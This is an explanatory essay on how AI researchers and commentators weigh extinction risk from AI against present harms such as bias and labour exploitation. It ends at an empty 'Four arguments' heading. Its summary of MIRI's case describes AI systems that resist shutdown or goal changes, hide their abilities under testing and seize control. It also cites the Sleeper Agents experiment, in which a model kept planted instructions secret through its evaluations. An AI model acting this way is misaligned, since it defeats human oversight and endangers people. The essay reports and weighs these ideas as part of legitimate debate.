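# How leading AI figures rank extinction risk against other harms from AI

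## What is being ranked and how the disagreement began

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some think that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from people, and that preventing this matters more than anything else in the field. Others would start with the harm AI systems already do, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, or with the laws and public bodies needed to handle any danger from AI.

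### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to destroy its future potential permanently and drastically. Extinction is only one of the four ways this could happen on Bostrom's list, though public debate often treats "existential" and "extinction" as synonyms. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates forever, reaches its full technological powers in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches them in good shape and later ruins everything. So a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

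A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. In the 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called global disasters of this sort "endurable", but warned that endurable does not mean acceptable. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be horrible, yet humanity could eventually recover. To compare such disasters with extinction, Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because the second also destroys every later generation. People who agree with Parfit will tend to put extinction in a class of its own, while those who disagree can still regard it as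 terrible, but place it at the far end of a scale that also includes pandemics and wars.

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, weapons, environmental damage and harm to workers in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Such lists usually include privacy and copyright violations too.

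Two research communities study these concerns. AI safety focuses on risks from highly capable systems, especially those that could compete with humans for control. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and social harm. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis", and admits he leans towards the safety side. Relations are worse than that suggests. Häggström recalls a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who until a few months earlier had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other".

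The names cause some of the trouble. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety issue for the people it harms. Calling only the other side "ethics" is also odd, because concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position. "Existential" is also used for risks to the existence of a particular person or community. Many writers have tried "near-term" and "long-term" instead, but Häggström would drop those terms because transformative AI may arrive within a decade. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast put the median date three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

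### Three questions inside one ranking

Someone who says one risk "comes first" may mean that it is the most likely, that it would be the worst, or that people should work on it now.

Bostrom's scheme measures how bad a harm would be by its scope (how many people it affects, including later generations) and its severity (how badly it affects each of them), and treats probability as a separate variable. Existential risks are those where the harm is "crushing" and reaches nearly all future generations. A risk can meet this definition however unlikely it is. People in the field call their own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe their p(doom), and two people can mean the same thing by existential risk while one has a p(doom) of 1% and the other of 50%.

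What to work on now also depends on whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk, whether the work can wait, and what one owes to people who are suffering today. Two researchers could agree that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity this century and that nothing could be worse, yet spend a grant differently. One might study how to keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, because the problem may take decades to solve. The other might audit welfare software, because nobody can test safeguards on superintelligence before it exists, and families whom the software has wrongly cut off need money this month.

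In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, found that 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and argued that few experts therefore saw a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, but he was still worried because the problem was hard and work on it ought to start well in advance. Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni mainly criticized, had never claimed that superintelligence was close. Dafoe and Russell were right on this point, because Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and the answer does not settle whether to begin work on the problem. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) concludes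 that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about timing than about how important and how tractable present work on the problem was.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng also doubted that the problem was tractable. In a much-repeated remark, he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that nobody could do anything useful about either yet. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, separates how bad a harm is from how urgent it is. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Hinton calls the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and adds that the latter are "happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

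Prunkl and Whittlestone offer four finer distinctions. Researchers can choose between current and much more advanced AI, between immediate and distant effects, between well-understood and speculative problems, and between problems of any size and only the very largest. Each is a matter of degree, and a choice on one doesn't determine the others. For example, whether unfair algorithms already in use might fix inequality in place for generations is a question about both today's technology and the distant future. They placed much of their own work in that area, and thought others had neglected it because of the habit of sorting everything into "near" and "long". They suspect that the real tension is between certainty and size, because the problems that could be largest are mostly the ones people understand least.

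### From the first open letter to the clash of 2023

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about extinction to a wide audience in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which eventually drew 11,251 signatures. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", drawing on economics and law as well as computer science. They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but did not use the word extinction. An attached paper gave examples of research topics, from unemployment to the control of very capable machines.

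The list of signatories is more surprising than the text. Bostrom, Hinton, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn of AI catastrophe. But Etzioni also signed, and so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent sceptic of extinction risk. They could all support a call for research because it did not require them to rank one danger above another.

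The other community was building its own institutions in the same years. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, both annual, began in early 2018. Bristow and colleagues trace this community to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, whereas the safety community grew out of older problems about controlling machines and a circle of people committed to reducing existential risk. The two groups read different literatures and often never met. By 2019 the split was familiar enough for Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to argue against it in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, which called the apparent disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake.

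The disagreement reached the general public in 2023 through two short texts. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Companies and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask for an end to all AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on sale.

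Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, advised on the drafting and also signed. The total later passed 31,000. Some early names were fake, which the institute blamed on a leak before publication, and some genuine signatories had reservations.

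The word "extinction" does not appear in this letter either. Its rhetorical questions are about propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Critics in AI ethics nevertheless objected that it gave speculative risks too much attention, including those who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of language models that the institute had cited to support its case. The institute replied in its FAQ that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and that it had backed action on both. That reply answers a charge of ignoring present harms, but it does not quite answer the critics' complaint about the balance of attention.

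The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposes no policy. The center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let people who took them seriously see how many others did. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed companies whose training runs the first letter had sought to halt. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

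The Statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't say whether extinction should come before fraud or discrimination among the dangers of AI. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of confronting the threat to human existence while also grappling with misinformation and malicious use. Still, calling something a "global priority" claims a large share of limited attention, and some readers immediately took it that way. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that global priorities should be the most important and most urgent problems humanity faces. They thought that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. They proposed building strong research communities to work on the better-understood risks of actual systems,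 which they also thought was the best protection against existential risk, according to a summary by Seth Lazar's research group, the MINT Lab, in *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*.

### Why "safety against ethics" is too crude

After that spring, journalists could describe the field as two opposing camps, a picture that Bristow and colleagues wrote their paper to dispute and call a "false binary". In the stereotype, the ethics camp sees AI's problems as social, distrusts claims about rapid progress and cares about people who are already disadvantaged. The safety camp sees the problem as technical, believes those claims and takes its morality from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available.

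Bristow and colleagues accept that some of this is accurate. They write that the root difference is arguably over AI agents that escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build such agents, while ethics researchers put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. This leads to many other differences, including over urgency and how to divide money. Safety researchers also tend to count everyone's welfare equally, including that of future people, while ethics researchers tend to give extra weight to those who are worst off now.

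Contrary to the stereotype, people who hold one of these opinions do not always hold the others. People in both communities distrust technology companies to police themselves, want binding rules, and fear that flaws built into AI today will be hard to remove later. Each community is divided over whether freely downloadable models are dangerous and how much the race between companies can be slowed. Some people on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI, while others on each side are sceptical of that concern. Several groups belong to neither camp: accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, open-source programmers, security specialists, and people in poorer countries whose main worry may be access.

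The paper is a conceptual map and does not count anyone, so it cannot show how many researchers fit a stereotype. It also omits some references to protect individuals, which makes parts of it hard to check. Studies of co-authorship do find two communities, with researchers on each side publishing mostly with others on the same side. But a person's community is a poor guide to how that person ranks the risks. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible and human-centred AI, signed the extinction statement. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter on "both present harms and emerging threats". The institute's later campaigns have also addressed both kinds of concern. A 2025 call with 134,015 signatories seeks to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it.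 A March 2026 declaration opposes replacing people with machines and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

Sorting people by what they would put first is therefore more useful. The extinction-first view is that preventing extinction or permanent loss of control should outrank other AI priorities. People usually hold this view because of how bad the outcome would be, so they can hold it even if their p(doom) is fairly low.

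People who hold the present-harms-first view think documented harms to living people should outrank speculative future ones. Many of them think the extinction scenario is fantasy, but one can hold the view without believing that. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but still recommends dealing with more urgent harms first, especially while researchers are short of resources.

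Those who take the institutions-first view would build the capacity to govern AI before relying on any one forecast of its dangers. Lazar and colleagues came close to this view in 2023 when they emphasized who controls the technology. Of the three views, it is the hardest to identify from its demands alone. The pause letter's demands included regulators, audits and liability rules. Someone who fears extinction can want all of these as a way to prevent it, while an institutions-first advocate wants them whether or not that fear turns out to be justified.

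## The case for putting extinction risk first

The best-known argument for the extinction-first view is a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It argues that if any company or country builds superintelligence, everyone will die, including the people who built it. MIRI's *The Problem* is a shorter, free version of the case. Six people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote it independently of the book, according to the repost on the web forum LessWrong (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

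### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. People may soon build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. Nobody knows how to make the goals of such a system reliably safe.
3. A system with the wrong goals could take control of the world and keep it.
4. People would get no second chance.

In early 2025 MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without records of human games and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. AI could also help design its own successors, with each improvement speeding up the next. Go is a weak guide to other tasks, because the program could play against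 itself endlessly and every game had a clear winner. But progress since then has supported MIRI's view. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes AI going from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026.

The worry about AI's goals applies even if AI has no feelings or desires. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. MIRI argues that any system that can finish long, difficult projects in an unpredictable world must be persistent in the same way. People who want to switch off such a system or change its goal are obstacles to it, because either step would make its current goal harder to reach.

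Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well. They understand little of what happens inside, and they can't just write a safe goal into it. *Why ASI alignment is hard* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) breaks the difficulty into stages: people cannot specify exactly what they want, build exactly what they specify, or know exactly what they have built. MIRI compares training with evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nourishing food until they invented junk food. An AI system could likewise acquire a goal that fits its developers' wishes during training but departs from them once it has new options.

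Tests may not reveal a hidden goal, because a system that understands its situation can behave well while it is weak and under observation. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which researchers planted instructions in a model and it kept them secret throughout its evaluations. The result is good evidence that tests can miss a hidden goal, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one.

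The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) explains that a system with a faulty goal would have a reason to seek power, even without a human lust for it, because nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources. MIRI compares such a system to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and so do about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments and construction would not speed up by nearly as much, but argues that a fast thinker would plan carefully and run cheap simulations, as designers of space probes do because real tests are so expensive. The system would also hide its abilities until it was sure of winning.

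This is the most speculative part of the argument. It is strongest if one system becomes far more capable than everything else before people notice, and weaker if people have other capable AI systems to defend them.

Extinction differs from most other dangers because it is irreversible. Engineers normally learn from failure, but MIRI thinks that methods for controlling superintelligence will have to work on the "first critical try", since there might be no second chance after a serious failure. A court can overturn an unfair benefits decision, and a country can rebuild after a war, though neither brings back the dead. If an AI system more capable than people held power and acted to keep it, people would have no obvious way to take it back.

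MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. The case for ranking extinction risk first does not depend on a figure that high. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field immediately.

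David Scott Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, argues most bluntly for putting extinction risk first. Krueger (2026) objected that a January 2026 survey on how societies could become more resilient as AI changed them assumed in its questions that humans would continue to exist. He expects AI to surpass people in every area in roughly five years, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not, through either a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of human influence. He argues that preventing it should be "an overriding priority", because "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

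Krueger's point holds in a world where humanity does go extinct, but he says himself that this outcome is not guaranteed. If the odds were even, a programme to protect people from fraud or unemployment would lose half its expected long-run value, but it would still help people in the meantime. Some resilience measures, such as better defences against engineered diseases, might also make extinction less likely. Showing that one priority should override the rest requires comparing how much good each would do.

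### The expected-value calculation

The expected value of an outcome is its size multiplied by its probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and extinction would kill all of them. A programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, would save an expected 8.2 million lives (0.001 × 8.2 billion).

A programme certain to save 100,000 lives would save about 0.0012% of the world's 8.2 billion people. A programme that costs the same and reduces extinction risk would save as many lives on average if it cut that risk by only 0.0012 percentage points, or about one chance in 82,000.

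| Cut in the risk of extinction (percentage points) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82 million |
| 0.1 | 8.2 million |
| 0.01 | 820,000 |
| 0.0012 | about 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 8,200 |

These figures are an illustration. Nobody has measured how far any real programme cuts the risk.

The calculation counts only people who are alive now, so someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never be born can still accept it. Parfit and Bostrom thought extinction uniquely bad because it would also prevent every later generation from existing, and critics of the extinction-first view often criticize that idea. Counting future people would make the totals far larger and the argument more controversial, but the extinction-first view doesn't depend on counting them.

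The calculation also works with a modest p(doom). The starting risk matters mainly because it limits how much risk can be removed. If the risk were 1%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove a tenth of it, which is ambitious but imaginable. If the risk were one in a million, removing all of it would save 8,200 expected lives, and the programme that is certain to save 100,000 would be much better.

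The calculation also depends on moral assumptions. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone as worth the same as saving 8.2 million people for certain. Many people would prefer the certainty, or give extra weight to the worst off, and no one can show by arithmetic that they are wrong.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk is the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it, multiplied by how vulnerable that is. With extinction, the exposure is as large as it could be, at 8.2 billion people, and this is the only number in the calculation that is well known. But Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to serve as the hazard, and thinks that more mundane losses are far more likely.

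### Probabilities nobody can measure

No experiment could detect a change of 0.0012 percentage points in the risk of extinction. If tiny probabilities of enormous losses can outweigh everything else, anyone with a terrible enough story could claim the whole budget. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* therefore argues for dismissing long-range forecasts made with little confidence and concentrating on damage that people can already observe.

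Defenders reply that the risk is not tiny. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology they cannot be confident of surviving is a "credible near-term risk" that justifies precautions. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post with similar premises, answered that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any particular one should start very low. That would be reasonable if nothing distinguished this decade from the others, but companies are now trying to build superintelligence, and AI is already proving famous conjectures.

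A single programme makes only a tiny difference to the risk of extinction, as is true of most safety work. One inspector barely changes a country's chance of a nuclear accident, yet few people would conclude that inspection is pointless.

The objection is stronger for choices between projects. A funder may be unable to tell whether a grant would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points or by 0.00001. The first would save 820,000 expected lives and the second 820, so the same calculation could put the grant far above or far below the programme that saves 100,000. A high p(doom) doesn't help much here. According to the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, some people give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, while others think it can but won't. Only the second group has much reason to expect a grant or a law to make a difference.

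### Whether the work lowers the risk

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of both companies, responded that month in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026). He writes that people with Coxon's fears have sponsored safety work, but that none of it has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. He thinks their warnings have instead helped make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whom Marcus quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and concedes that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (alignment means making AI pursue the goals people intend).

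Work that might backfire is a bigger problem for the calculation than work that merely fails. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, a 6% chance of raising it by the same amount, and otherwise no effect. On average, it would cause 82,000 deaths. The worry is plausible because research that makes AI more obedient also tends to make it more useful, and so may speed up the race. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a forum essay that opposes halting development, describes alignment and capabilities research as "almost inseparable".

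MIRI agrees with much of this criticism. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could solve alignment, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a deadly one, and everyone else has strong incentives to oversell their favourite idea. It concludes that governments should stop the technology. So evidence that alignment research has achieved little counts against funding more of it, but not against every way of reducing the risk.

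### From losing control to killing everyone

Marcus's main objection in the same article is that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how motive and intelligence lead to the "complete annihilation of the human species". He expects AI to become superintelligent eventually but doubts that it will try to take over any time soon. Even if it did both, he says, someone would still have to explain how that leads to extinction. He calls the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak and unconvincing. He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works.

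*AI 2027*, a forecast published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, includes an ending in which AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, silently infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones. MIRI describes how people could die without any attack, if machines copied themselves so quickly that their waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months, much as builders destroy the weeds on a construction site without bearing them any grudge.

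MIRI also argues that it doesn't need to explain in detail how an AI would kill everyone, because a person playing chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. That is a fair reply to somebody who asks exactly which weapon the AI would use. It is a weaker reply to Marcus, because humanity could lose to an AI without being wiped out, just as a chess player can lose with many pieces still on the board. To kill everyone, an AI system would have to reach people on remote islands and in submarines, or else ruin the whole planet, and it would need a reason to do so. MIRI's reasons are that survivors might build a rival AI and that everyone depends on resources the system could use for something else. These reasons are plausible but well short of proof.

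The objection weakens the case for the word "extinction" more than it weakens the ranking. If a takeover killed half of humanity, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would still save 4.1 million expected lives. If it killed nobody but left people permanently powerless, counting lives would not capture the loss, but it would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. In 2023, the safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated the two risks separately. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time at 46%.

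In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen argues that the discussion has focused too much on AI that escapes control. He sees the fundamental danger as the power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it, because it would make terrible technologies easier to create. In his view, many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find a machine rebellion implausible.

### Pinker and Alexander

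The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects several of the premises. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accuses those who fear extinction of building a chain of abstract reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another".

Chains of this kind do lose strength quickly. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 41% chance. At 50% each, the chance would fall to about 6%, and at 10% each, to 0.01%. In that last case, a programme would need to remove about an eighth of the entire risk to match the one that saves 100,000 lives. So Pinker's point can defeat the argument, but only for someone who very strongly doubts nearly every premise. It also matters whether the list of premises is complete. Marcus would add another for the move from takeover to annihilation,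 whereas Nielsen would point out that some routes to catastrophe skip some of the premises.

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined on the grounds that debates are a "spectator sport", but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered in October, and Pinker replied at length in November.

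Pinker and Alexander disagree largely about what intelligence is. Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that the argument depends only on the common-sense idea that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will become more intelligent still until, at some point, they pass humans. He adds that models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, which suggests a general ability.

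Alexander also reviews Pinker's past doubts about AI progress. In 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander notes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander clearly has the stronger case on whether AI will keep improving, but that does not answer Pinker's point about experiments. A system could be superb at mathematics, where it can check its own work, and still need months of laboratory tests to develop a weapon or a factory. MIRI's comparison with space probes is one reply, though nobody knows how far simulation can replace testing.

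Pinker's doubts about motive are harder to settle. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, the notes to a podcast with Pinker, Michael Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. It doesn't have to, and MIRI has agreed since 2014. MIRI argues that power is useful for other goals, which applies fully only to systems that pursue a goal persistently and without limit. The main dispute is over whether developers will end up building such systems.

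Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, identifies two further disagreements. Pinker thinks AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity protects against disaster, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply. In *AI 2027*, the system waits until it seems trustworthy, and does not kill anyone until it has its own factories. AI's dependence on people does protect them today, but it would stop doing so if companies automated chip-making and power supply.

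The other disagreement is about numbers. Pinker calls Alexander's estimates of the odds of extinction "moods with decimal points". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker reports that those estimates range from one in five to one in three. No established method produces such figures, but anyone who treats the risk as negligible is also making an estimate, and has no better method for it.

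### How one outsider weighs the argument

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to join its scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers explains that he did so because the stakes were so high and he did not know how worried he ought to be, not because he shared Tsimerman's level of concern.

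Gowers bases part of the case on expected value. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is surely worth the effort. He reports that Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably help far more than mathematics, at least in the short term.

Gowers had long worried more about climate change. He admits that he avoided reading about extinction from AI partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. When he spoke with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. He now thinks his arguments from that time were among those that come to mind first and that specialists answered long ago. When he finally read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finished it within 24 hours and found it better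 than he had expected.

Still, he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular estimate, and wants only to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously. That is a sensible response to the calculation, because uncertainty about a very large loss is a good reason to investigate it but a much weaker reason to give up everything else.

### Ban it, slow it down, or solve alignment while building

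People who put extinction first disagree about what to do. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it would not destroy humanity, which MIRI thinks could take several generations of research. As a first step, it asks governments to build an "off switch" by tracking specialised hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes this will appeal to people who reject a full ban, because governments could also use the switch in smaller emergencies. Krueger also wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and thinks other measures cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

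Others would slow development or pause it by agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called on companies to "pace the frontier", which Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, explains as coordinating to slow AI progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a fictional dialogue, the supporter of a pause explains that the United States and China would slow the training of new systems while people kept using the current ones. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, disagrees with allies who worry about regulating too much. Grace thinks the harm from overregulating would be minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little, and that a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to forget to start again.

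A third group wants to solve alignment while building AI. *AI pause will likely backfire* supports this approach by pointing to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and, in the essay's account, spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments.

Alexander wants a pause but also wants to prepare for its failure. According to a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pact among the companies that take alignment most seriously. If both fail, he wants those companies to stay ahead of their rivals and use the lead to make their systems safe. He therefore opposes campaigns that urge careful companies to stop on their own and careful employees to resign. Buterin objects that this fallback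 amounts to accelerating on the theory that the good side must get there first. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander about preparing for both outcomes, but thinks that reasonable calls to stop probably help in either case.

Much of this disagreement depends on the chance of surviving a race. Suppose, using invented figures, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and 50% without one. The overall chance of survival is 54%, and most of it comes from the cases where the race goes on. A campaign that raised the chance of a pause to 15%, but cut survival without one to 45% by driving careful people out of the leading companies, would lower the total to about 52%. If the chance of surviving a race is only 5%, which is closer to MIRI's view, and the same campaign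 cuts it to 4.5%, the total rises from 13.5% to about 17%. Two people who care equally about extinction can therefore disagree about whether a worried engineer should resign.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a conditional pause, in which one leading company would stop training more capable systems, move the staff to alignment and product work, and invite its rivals to do the same. It would resume training if they did not. Irving concedes that this may be no easier to arrange than an unconditional pause, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was influencing its rivals, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

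## The case for putting present harms first

The best-known advocates of putting present harms first would begin with the AI systems that companies and governments already use on people, whereas those who call for a ban or a pause mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet. These advocates include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; and the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies AI's social consequences. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji are known for auditing commercial software. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found that face-analysis products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini later found that the companies in that audit had reduced their errors.

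### The reply to the pause letter

Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied on 31 March 2023 to the pause letter, which had cited their paper *Stochastic Parrots*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They thought the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

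Gebru and colleagues asked for regulation to enforce transparency. They said people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products put out. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They did not want to leave such decisions to academics, because they thought many academics depended on Silicon Valley for money.

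The letter did ask for independent audits and liability for harm, so the charge that it addressed none of these harms is too strong. But its main demand, a halt to training larger systems, would have done little for the people on Gebru and colleagues' list, because it would have left GPT-4 and every other existing product in use. Gebru and colleagues also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever the laboratories build. They described the race to build larger systems as a series of decisions that companies make for profit and that regulation can therefore change.

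### Four arguments

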